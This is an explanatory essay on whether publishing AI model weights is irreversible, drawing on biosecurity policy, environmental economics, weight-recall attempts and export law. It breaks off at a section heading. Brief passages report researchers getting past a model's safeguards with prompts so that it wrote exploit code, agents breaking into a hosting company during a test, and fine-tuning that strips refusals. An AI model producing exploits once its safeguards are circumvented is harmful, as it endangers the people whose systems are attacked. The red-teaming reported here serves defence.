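# What becomes irreversible when AI model weights are released

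## The release decision and the argument about it

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and they then determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. After training, the developer can either keep the weights and let people use the model through a service, or publish them for anyone to download.

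People on several sides of AI policy call the publication of model weights irreversible. In the debate about biological weapons, some people think governments should control DNA, laboratory equipment and other materials, and leave companies free to publish whatever models they like. Their critics answer that relying on material controls alone is reckless, because nobody can take back a published model. Whether that argument works depends on what exactly becomes permanent when a developer publishes weights.

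### Open and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, so others can use the model only through a service the developer controls. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that an open-source model should also come with enough information and code for outsiders to study and change the system, though people still argue about how much of the training process that includes. The difference matters little for questions about misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model.

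The Chinese startup Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), as a service and then published its weights. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it released the model on July 16, 2026 and the weights on July 27. For the eleven days in between, only Moonshot held the weights, so it could have altered the model for everyone or switched it off. After July 27 it could still do this to its own service, but not to the copies on other people's machines.

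Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists four things a developer can do while a model stays closed: update safety filters, revoke a user's access, monitor how people use the model, and shut the whole system down. Many intermediate arrangements exist, such as limiting a model to the company's own staff or releasing it to approved applicants. Zhang sharply distinguishes all of these from letting the public download the weights, because the developer then loses all four powers.

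People who have downloaded a model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change its behaviour. This costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on its own discharge letters so that it writes in the house style. Zhang notes that a malicious user can also use fine-tuning to remove a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests, or to add harmful capabilities, without anyone seeing it happen.

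Scaffolding is software around a model, such as search, tools and memory, that lets the model do more without changing its weights. For example, a model that has never seen an article can still summarise it if the scaffolding fetches the text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that scaffolding can raise a model's biological capabilities and may unlock help that the model alone would withhold. It recommends that evaluators test the complete system. A developer can't fully do this before releasing weights, because some of the scaffolding that people will use doesn't exist yet.

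### Materials-first policy

Biological weapons come up in this debate because developers have become less sure of what their models can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop such weapons. A developer can build some of those safeguards into the service for a closed model and improve them later, but for an open-weight model it has to rely on whatever safeguards survive in the weights.

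Supporters of materials-first policy argue that the irreversibility of a release shouldn't decide whether a model is released. They want governments to rely on physical controls against biological weapons, meaning rules on materials, equipment and orders, and to leave the release of models unrestricted. They reason that a weapon needs materials whatever its maker has read, and that governments can control materials far more easily than they can control what people read.

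Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, stated the view plainly in *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball argued that a chatbot can explain a difficult French dish to someone who still can't cook it, and that a weapon-maker likewise needs practical know-how, specialised machines and, in almost all cases, a substantial laboratory. The machines come through specialised supply chains, which regulators can watch.

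Ball argued that software is different because it spreads the way knowledge does. To keep capable models away from a determined attacker, a government would have to clear the internet of open models, the scientific datasets that could train new ones, and the free tools for building them. An attacker would ignore any lesser rule. Ball compared this to the difference between a school system choosing its biology textbooks and forbidding the publication of unapproved ones, which is another kind of power. He therefore proposed to regulate almost every part of the chain except the AI: export rules for DNA synthesis machines, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks on customers of data centres and "cloud labs" (automated laboratories that run experiments on remote instruction). He also proposed diplomacy to spread these rules abroad, and accepted that some risk would remain.

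The essay's second argument has held up less well. Ball doubted that chatbots gave an attacker much beyond what the internet already offered, and cited a RAND study in which groups planning a hypothetical attack did not do statistically significantly better with a language model than without one. That was a fair reading in early 2024, but it is weaker now that AI systems outscore PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. The case for materials-first policy, however, depends on the physical steps staying hard to complete and easy to monitor, not on models lacking useful information. Ball's emphasis has also shifted. In May 2026 he co-wrote a New York Times op-ed, which Currier (2026) excerpts under its title, *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough*, warning of immediate risks from AI and asking the government to act. The 2024 essay is best read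 as a clear statement of a position rather than as Ball's current view.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar case in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue against "nonproliferation", the attempt to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. That approach was at least somewhat enforceable for nuclear weapons, they say, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI has no equivalent requirement. The core techniques are public and rivals catch up within months, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models, then license releases, then keep tightening the rules. A biological attack, however, still has physical and practical requirements. The attacker must procure materials, get access to equipment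 and apply know-how that no text fully conveys, and governments can already intervene at those points, whether or not an AI was involved. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to spread defences across society instead of relying on one barrier.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every measure aimed at models. They place voluntary pre-release evaluations near the mild end of their scale and say these could give defenders more time if done well. A pure materials-first policy is a useful position to argue about, but the published writers who come closest to it tend to have reservations like this one.

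Support for this position can also look broader than it is, because almost everyone likes its first half. On June 3, 2026, a large group of scientists, executives and former officials published an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asking American legislators to make screening of DNA and RNA orders compulsory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress (IFP), organised the letter. Under screening, a company that makes DNA to order checks each request for sequences of concern and verifies that the customer is legitimate before shipping anything. The signatories also want providers to keep records, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed, including one split into innocent-looking orders. Many large providers already do this voluntarily. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA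 Supply Chain* rates synthetic DNA as the point on the path to a biological weapon where controls currently have the most leverage.

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI all signed, as did Kapoor and Ball. People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy could sign because the text commits them to very little about AI. The signatories wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI", and they described the evidence on present-day threats as mixed.

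Signing it therefore did not mean opposing limits on models. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed and explained the next day that screening should not be the only guardrail. She wants it to be part of a layered defence that includes managed access, in which only vetted users can use sensitive tools. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and he wants mandatory testing of capable models as well. The think tank CSIS takes a similar position in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, where it treats safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical chokepoints and considers no single measure sufficient. Materials-first policy differs in its second half, the claim that governments can leave model releases alone once physical controls are in place.

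### The one-way-bet argument

The one-way-bet argument is an objection to that second half. If physical controls fail after a developer has released a dangerous model's weights, nobody can undo the release, whereas a developer that has withheld them can still release them later if the worry proves unfounded. On this argument, materials-first policy is therefore unsafe. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a forum post from mid-2026, supports starting with physical chokepoints but comes close to this argument, naming open-weight release as the strongest objection to stopping there.

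### The dispute of July 2026

The same idea came up in national politics a few weeks after the screening letter, in a dispute that began over trade and competition. Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies that it accused of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, though both sell mostly closed models. By August 3, Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 names.

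The signatories conceded that once a developer releases weights, the weights are beyond its control, and modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they denied that release should therefore be prohibited. They argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength. In their view, closed models can also fail, through a breach or in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on only a few of them concentrates the risk. Open weights, they said, let a wide community of researchers look for flaws and build safeguards.

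Nearly all of this reasoning comes from software security, and the letter contains nothing about biological weapons, so it is weak evidence for materials-first policy. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta all signed it, and leaders from each company had also signed the June letter. Signing both doesn't show that a company endorses the whole policy, because it can want DNA screening, and want Washington to avoid premature restrictions, without believing that screening makes restrictions unnecessary forever.

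Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website on July 27, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. He said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address the danger, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning an attack.

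He did think that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". To address misuse, he proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He said the testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree to it out of self-interest. He also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, mainly out of concern about authoritarian governments.

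Amodei disagreed most sharply with the industry letter about who gains from broad access. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei worries that in biology an attacker could move fast while a defence would take years even in the best case. He says tests should settle such questions. But a mandatory test before release is useful only if a bad result can delay or stop the release, so his proposal does amount to a conditional limit on publishing weights. An opinion piece in Semafor that same month was more fatalistic. It argued that enforcing a ban on open models is futile, so society should prepare for powerful ones that anybody can download and run without guardrails.

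### Three things "irreversible" could refer to

Amodei and the industry signatories agree that a developer loses control of weights it has published. But the one-way-bet argument holds only if the release also makes a lasting change in what dangerous people can do, and there are at least three things the release might make permanent.

Released facts are pieces of information that become public through a model's release, as they would through a publication. For example, someone might ask a newly released model why a common laboratory test keeps giving false readings, get the right explanation, and post it online. People could then read the explanation without using the model, and they would still know it if every copy of the weights were deleted.

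A released model is also a reusable tool that people can run, fine-tune and scaffold for new purposes indefinitely. Someone who saves a copy in 2026 can fine-tune it in 2029 on data that nobody had collected when the developer decided to release it.

The last is the capability floor, the highest capability that anyone with a given budget can get from publicly available models at a given time. Suppose the best model a student can run for $1,000 answers half the questions on a hard biology exam. If a developer then publishes one that answers three quarters of them for the same money, the floor rises for everyone with $1,000 to spend.

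## What it means to call something irreversible

Judging whether any of these three is permanent requires a definition of "irreversible", and the fullest discussion of the word comes from environmental policy. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, observes that most people would be more careful with a decision that destroys something for good than with one that destroys something they can recreate. Governments wrote that intuition into the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures.

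Few people who call something irreversible define the term. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the idea and found a definition in only about a quarter of them. The articles applied the term to changes, the points at which changes happen, their effects and the states they lead to. So two people can agree that something is irreversible while talking about different things.

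### The objection that everything is irreversible

In one sense every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have the afternoon back. Delay is irreversible too, because if a government holds up an oil project for five years, nobody gets the oil when they otherwise would have. Publishing a model's weights and keeping them private for another week are both irreversible in this sense.

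Sunstein answers that people who worry about irreversibility have in mind losses of a certain size and kind. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody wants a special policy to prevent it. Losing a large forest full of animals might call for such a policy, though losing a tiny forest with no wildlife hardly would. On this reading, irreversibility makes an already serious harm worse. American courts treat "irreparable harm" in much the same way. A plaintiff who wants a judge to halt a project before trial has to show that irreparable harm is likely and that the harm is serious. In 1987 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop presuming that environmental damage is irreparable, although it added that such damage often is.

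The kind of loss matters because some things have no real substitute. People who mourn a species of tiger don't see it as equivalent to a sum of money, and Sunstein thinks people often mean this when they call an extinction irreversible. He doesn't conclude that such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods all the time. His other conception of irreversibility, from economics, concerns the value of keeping an option open while evidence arrives.

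This answer accounts for the wisdom tooth, but it also makes calling something irreversible a weaker objection. If permanence only amplifies a harm, anyone who shows that a decision is permanent must still show that it is bad. The philosopher Kai Spiekermann's chapter *Irreversible Loss* (2022) similarly gives reasons for trying to avoid only some irreversible losses: prudence under uncertainty, people's concern for goods that will outlive them, and possible duties to later generations.

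The economists Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, answer the objection differently. They accept that nobody can change a past decision, but point out that people can repair the consequences of some decisions and not others. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can make less next month, but one who builds too large a factory is stuck with it for years. That is serious for the owner but negligible for the economy. Similarly, the death of one animal matters little to a species that can still reproduce, while the death of the last breeding pair ends it. This test is more useful than Sunstein's when the size of a harm is still in dispute, because we can often work out what people could do after the harm occurs before we know how bad it will be.

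### Acts, states and harms

The economic literature on the subject goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They imagined authorities deciding whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting. If development causes an "irreversible transformation of the environment", they reasoned, people lose the benefits of preservation for ever. For redwoods that seems right. But the step from a permanent transformation to a permanent loss doesn't always hold, and it helps to separate three things that the word can describe:

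- An act is irrevocable if nobody can withdraw it or stop it from operating.
- A state of the world is unrestorable if neither people nor natural processes can bring it back.
- A harm is irreparable if nothing can make the people who suffered it as well off as they were before.

Verbruggen (2013) draws part of this distinction in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*. He writes of revoking an action, which he measures by the cost of doing so at a given time, and of reversing a system, which means maintaining and restoring how well it functions.

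A government that regrets building a dam in a fragile valley can revoke the act by cancelling the licence and dismantling the wall, but restoring the valley is harder. Fisher and Krutilla explain that a reservoir on a muddy river fills with sediment, and that its waterlogged banks can slide when the water level drops, as they did at the Brownlee Reservoir in Hells Canyon. When the wall comes down, the river runs over different ground, and different plants and animals settle there.

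Whether anyone still suffers a harm depends on what they valued. An angler may be happy with the new river, while someone who loved the old valley won't be. Verbruggen argues more generally that whether one thing can substitute for another depends on how much people value the original's exact identity and how much they value its function. Fisher and Krutilla compare this to a museum, where most visitors can't tell an old master from a good copy, but even a suspicion of forgery will ruin a painting's price.

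A harm can also be permanent even when the condition that caused it is reversed. A city can clean up air pollution that kills 200 people a year, but it can't bring back those who have already died. Deaths from a biological attack would be permanent whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed model or a library, so their permanence alone can't show what is special about publishing weights.

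Calling a change irreversible can also imply that it is bad. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. A physicist who calls the cooling of tea irreversible is only describing it. Buhr and colleagues found that in environmental research the word often carries a judgement that the new state is worse, and sometimes serves mainly as a warning. When Amodei says that released weights "cannot be withdrawn", he is describing the act of release, and it would take a further argument to show that the release causes lasting harm.

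### Impossible, expensive or slow

People also use "irreversible" for changes that differ in how hard they are to undo. The most extreme are impossible to undo, such as the extinction of a species whose genetic information nobody has stored.

More often, people could undo the change, but only with great difficulty or expense. Sunstein suggests that there may be no clear line between the reversible and the irreversible, only degrees of difficulty in going back. Fisher and Krutilla credit the economist Burton Weisbrod with the point that if reversing a decision would take too many resources or too much time, that is already a reason to decide more carefully. The difficulty depends on who has to reverse the change, since a national government can dismantle a dam that the village below could never afford to remove. Politics can also make reversal harder. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses,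 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, warned that officials are reluctant to tear down a project once it is built, even if the law allows them to.

Other changes reverse themselves given enough time. A mature forest cleared by loggers may grow back through a long succession of plant and animal communities. Fisher and Krutilla estimate that in tropical climates it could look roughly like the original after several generations, at least to an undiscerning eye. In deserts, high mountains and the Arctic, they expect recovery to take centuries if it happens at all.

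Calling a slow change irreversible means little without a timescale. In the glossary of its latest assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the period of interest. The same melting ice could therefore be irreversible over a city's planning period but reversible over geological time. Buhr and colleagues found two influential climate studies that separated a "political" horizon of less than a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. One of the papers in their review, by Rosier and colleagues, used the phrase "permanently irreversible" to distinguish absolute irreversibility from the ordinary kind.

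The IPCC definition also counts only natural recovery, so a state could qualify as irreversible even if engineers could speed up the recovery. Verbruggen uses a stricter definition. He describes a scale from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, and calls only its absolute end irreversible. By his standard, a change that people could reverse at enormous expense is only very rigid. Both usages are valid, but showing that a change is irreversible in the IPCC's sense doesn't show that it is irreversible in Verbruggen's.

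The difficulty of reversal can also change over time. Fisher and Krutilla accept that growing knowledge may help ordinary landscapes recover sooner, though they doubt it will help extraordinary ones much. In other cases, reversal gets harder with every year of delay.

### Permanent causes with temporary effects

A spreading weed is an example of that second sort. Fisher and Krutilla list the introduction of foreign species, which they call "biological pollution", among the threats to native ones. Suppose an ornamental plant escapes from a nursery into the surrounding pasture. In the first week, one person with a spade could remove it. Ten years later it grows in every ditch in the region, nobody will ever get rid of it, and it costs local farmers $10 million a year in lost grazing.

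The weed is now permanent, but its cost may not be. A forum post called *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* offers a helpful way to think about this. It treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and looks at an action's counterfactual effects, meaning the difference between the world with the action and the world without it. One can ask how far those effects would fade once people stop adding to them, and how far people could reverse them by trying. For the weed, the effect in any year is a subtraction:

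*effect of the escape = farmers' losses with the escape − farmers' losses without it*

The farmers' losses come to $10 million at first. Over the years, local insects and fungi might begin to feed on the weed, reducing the losses to $2 million without anyone intervening. The effect would then have mostly faded, even though the weed is still in every ditch.

Or the farmers might release a beetle that eats the weed and keeps it too thin to matter. This is an offset, a later measure that brings a risk back to its earlier level although its cause remains. (Environmental policy also uses "offset" for making up a loss somewhere else, for example by planting a new forest to replace a felled one. That is compensation and leaves the original damage where it was.)

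An offset can be as good as undoing the escape while it works, but it is more fragile. If somebody had dug up the plant in the first week, the farmers could have forgotten about it. With the beetle, they have to keep watch, because a hard winter that kills the beetles would bring the weed back. They also bear the burden of the nursery's mistake. And the beetle may do well in the valleys but not in the hills, so the regional average could look fine while some farms are still losing their pasture.

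A temporary effect can also do permanent damage before it ends. If the weed crowds out the last population of a native flower before the beetle arrives, controlling the weed won't bring the flower back. Fisher and Krutilla report that the United States had lost more than 500 known species since 1600. They place about two thirds of the recent losses in Hawaii, where people had cleared forests for crops and introduced foreign species.

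### Four questions to ask

Asking four narrower questions about the weed, or about anything a model release leaves behind, is more informative than asking whether it is irreversible.

1. Can anyone take it back? A useful answer says who could do it, at what price and by when. For the weed, the answer changed from "anyone with a spade" to "nobody" within ten years.

2. Does its force fade? This concerns what happens without any deliberate effort. A cause can stay exactly as it was and matter less because the world around it has changed.

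3. Can a later measure offset its effect? The measure has to arrive before the worst of the harm, reach the places where the harm would occur, and have someone willing to keep it going. A measure that could work in principle but that nobody has paid for is not yet an offset.

4. Would it have come about anyway? Suppose a second nursery was selling the same plant, and that it would have escaped from there three years later. From the fourth year on, the farmers would be losing $10 million a year in either case, so the first escape adds nothing more. It cost them $30 million in total, although the weed will be there for ever. This is little comfort to the farmers, whose losses continue. Fading and offsets reduce the danger itself, whereas a "yes" here reduces only the part of it that one decision is responsible for. It is also an easy excuse to abuse, since each nursery could point to the other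 and neither would bother with a fence. The first nursery needs evidence that the second escape really was coming, and roughly when.

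## Why published weights cannot be recalled, and what can still be withdrawn

A developer who regrets publishing model weights often has only hours to take them back, because copying a file takes no skill and the copy works exactly as well as the original.

### How the copies spread

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. At first there is one public copy, which the developer can delete. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, collected comments from hosting companies for its 2024 report on open-weight models. GitHub pointed out that most things people post online stay obscure, and become widely available only if others find and share them. So a student who uploads a small model by mistake and deletes it ten minutes later may well have undone the release. A well-known laboratory can't count on that, because many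 people are waiting for its models and start downloading at once.

Some of those people upload the files again, under their own accounts or on other sites. Others share them through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Mistral, a French AI company, released its own model Mixtral 8x7B this way in December 2023, which meant that from the start it could not withdraw the model by deleting a single copy.

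Users then make smaller versions of the weights, mostly for convenience. The most common method, quantisation, stores each weight with less precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. At half a byte per weight, it takes up only 3.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold, and usually loses a little quality. Another method, pruning, removes some of the weights. Both methods complicate a recall because the smaller file no longer matches the original, so a hosting site that searches for exact duplicates will miss it.

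Users also modify the model. Some fine-tune it on their own data, others merge it with a second model by combining the two sets of weights, and a few remove its safeguards. NTIA notes that merging, like quantisation and pruning, doesn't require new data. The modified versions circulate under new names, and people copy and modify them in turn. A developer who wanted to recall the model would have to find all of these versions as well.

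Finally, private copies remain on company servers, university clusters and offline hard drives, and nobody has a list of them. Even if every public copy disappeared, the developer couldn't confirm that the recall had worked, and a single surviving copy would be enough for the weights to spread again.

### What a developer could do before

The four powers Zhang lists (updating filters, revoking access, monitoring use and shutting the model down) all require the model to run on machines the developer controls. The better these powers work, the more a developer loses by giving them up. In June 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US government tested several of them within three weeks.

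Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

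On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, effective immediately, to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the order as the first US use of export controls on an AI model instead of the chips that train it.

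Access came back in stages. On June 26 the department dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 initially returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government on access for its other partners.

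Revoking access was the most reliable of the four powers. Anthropic could cut off every user in the world and later restore access, either to everyone at once or to one organisation at a time. But the government had asked for a more selective cutoff, which Anthropic couldn't carry out.

Patching also worked, though not perfectly. While the models were offline, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the technique that Amazon found in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also says it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such techniques, so a developer has to be ready to patch again when another one is found. A developer can also publish a corrected version of downloadable weights, but people who prefer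 the uncorrected version can keep using the copy they have.

Monitoring and refusing individual requests are the weakest controls, because a dangerous request and a legitimate one can look identical. Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a cybersecurity test. Uren (2026) recounts in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with leading hosted models, which meant sending them the attackers' real commands. The models' safeguards interfered with the analysis, because the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an intruder.

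So Hugging Face downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own hardware to help work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This was a good use, and nobody had to approve it, but Z.ai could not have stopped a bad use either. Z.ai had released the model the day after the order against Anthropic, promising borderless access. If Washington or Beijing had objected a month later, there would have been no service to switch off for people who had already downloaded it.

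A developer that publishes weights therefore gives up the power to switch the model off, along with several less reliable controls. Closed models are imperfectly supervised too, but the loss is still real, because the power to switch a model off is the one that matters if it turns out to be much more dangerous than anyone expected. Even that power only prevents further use. Switching off Fable 5 did not retrieve the answers it had given in its first three days.

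### Attempts to take weights back

Developers have tried several times to withdraw model weights. The best-known attempt followed a leak. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had shared the files through BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them. Some of the material came down, but the torrent kept circulating and hobbyists kept building new models from the weights. In July 2023, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor. NTIA cites The Verge's report on the leak when it warns that people can strip a model's safeguards and then pass it on freely.

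Meta didn't publish the first LLaMA but gave the weights to people it had selected. Each of them then had a copy, so one careless recipient could end Meta's control over the model. When a developer hosts a model instead, it can cut off an approved user who turns out to be untrustworthy, and that user keeps no copy.

In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying it had forgotten to do the toxicity testing that Microsoft required before a release. Other people had downloaded the weights before the takedown, and they soon put copies back on Hugging Face. The team had released the model under a permissive licence, so those who reposted it could argue that the licence allowed it.

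Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that generates realistic speech, in August 2025. It disabled the code repository early in September, saying that people had used the system in ways that didn't fit its stated purpose. Users had already copied the code and weights, and reposted them elsewhere.

After these withdrawals, casual users could no longer find an official version, and Microsoft was no longer distributing models it had doubts about. Anyone willing to search for half an hour could still get the weights. That may be acceptable for a model that occasionally produces rude output, but it would be a poor result if the concern were misuse by a few determined people.

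Three cases are a small sample, and probably a biased one. If a developer deletes an obscure model before anybody notices, the recall succeeds and no journalist writes about it. The failures therefore suggest that recall fails for models many people want, including the most capable ones, but they don't prove that it is always impossible.

Microsoft's team knew within a day that it had skipped a test. Evidence that a model is dangerous in some new way would normally take longer, because outside researchers have to obtain the model, design a study and run it. NTIA observes that most research on what these models can do uses models that developers have already released, so the evidence for restricting a model may come only after its weights are public, and long after deletion might have worked.

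### What governments and companies can still control

Copies that nobody can recall may still be hard to find or expensive to run. The obvious place to intervene is at hosting sites, which can delete a model, remove it from search results or ask users to identify themselves before downloading. Most people won't look elsewhere. But Hugging Face, a hosting site, told NTIA that people can also pass weights directly to each other or share them by torrent.

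Commercial use is easier to influence. A bank or hospital that builds a product on a model has lawyers, auditors and a known address, so it will usually comply with a licence or a sanctions list. Sanctions like those the US government considered in July 2026 can therefore change which models American businesses choose. They have little effect on someone working in secret, and NTIA notes that licence conditions can be hard to enforce.

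The hardware that very large models need is a more promising point of control. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or 1.4 terabytes if compressed to half a byte each. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about ten of them just to hold the compressed model. Few individuals own that much hardware, so most people who want to run such a model have to rent the machines or pay a company that already runs it.

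Renting computing power in a data centre leaves a customer account and a payment record. NTIA therefore thinks legal tools such as takedown requests are more likely to work against large or heavily used models, which tend to run in commercial data centres. Ball's proposed identity checks would also apply when customers rent from a data centre. Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

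This kind of control has gaps. A company that rents out machines knows who its customers are but not necessarily which models they are running, and finding out could mean inspecting private data that they pay it to protect. The company may also be in a country that doesn't require it to check. An organisation with its own machines, as Hugging Face had, doesn't need to rent. Smaller models are almost completely unaffected by this control, and more models count as small as hardware gets cheaper.

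A government could therefore make the published weights of the most capable models difficult for many people to use, at least for some years. This would be useful, but someone would have to maintain the checks, and every copy would remain available to anyone who got past them.

### How export law treats published weights

American export law generally treats publication as final. The US Export Administration Regulations, which govern what Americans may send abroad, don't apply to most software and technology that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software counts as published once someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. Weights that a developer shares only with approved researchers, on condition that they keep them private, would not seem to qualify.

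Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving a foreigner access to a closed model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, which export law can restrict. Letting the same person type questions into a hosted model probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights. The article finds it a considerable stretch for Commerce to argue otherwise on the grounds that a rival could collect enough answers to train an imitation. In June 2026 the government therefore used a doubtful legal power over a hosted model, and it worked because Anthropic could comply. If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the government would have had a weaker legal case, and the company could not have effectively cut off access by switching off its own service.

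The *Harvard Law Review* essay traces the legal exclusion to the First Amendment's free-speech protections, so it doesn't follow automatically from the practical difficulty of recall. Regulators have also made exceptions. They still control some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. The government could try to add model weights to these exceptions, though it would probably face a court challenge. If it succeeded, it would be unlawful for people within reach of American law to export the weights without any licence they required, but people abroad would still have the copies they had already obtained.

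The Biden administration treated publication as final in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that the rule did not cover published models, or any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. If one company had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its competitors would no longer have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶, even though that is above the original threshold.

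Fine-tuned versions of published models were exempt too, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had made much use of it.

China has since drafted its own controls. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The draft would restrict others, although Chinese analysts told the newspaper that companies could still export them if they followed the rules.

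EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that China's draft controls distinguish between transferring a technology and providing access to it, so a foreigner could keep using a controlled Chinese model through a website or an app. It also reports that advance registration for some transfers began the day the ministries published the draft. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas.

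Washington's June order restricted a form of access that Anthropic could end and restore at will. Beijing's draft focuses on the transfer of the technology itself, and would place the official check before publication, when the technology can still be withheld.

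## Released facts and the comparison with publication

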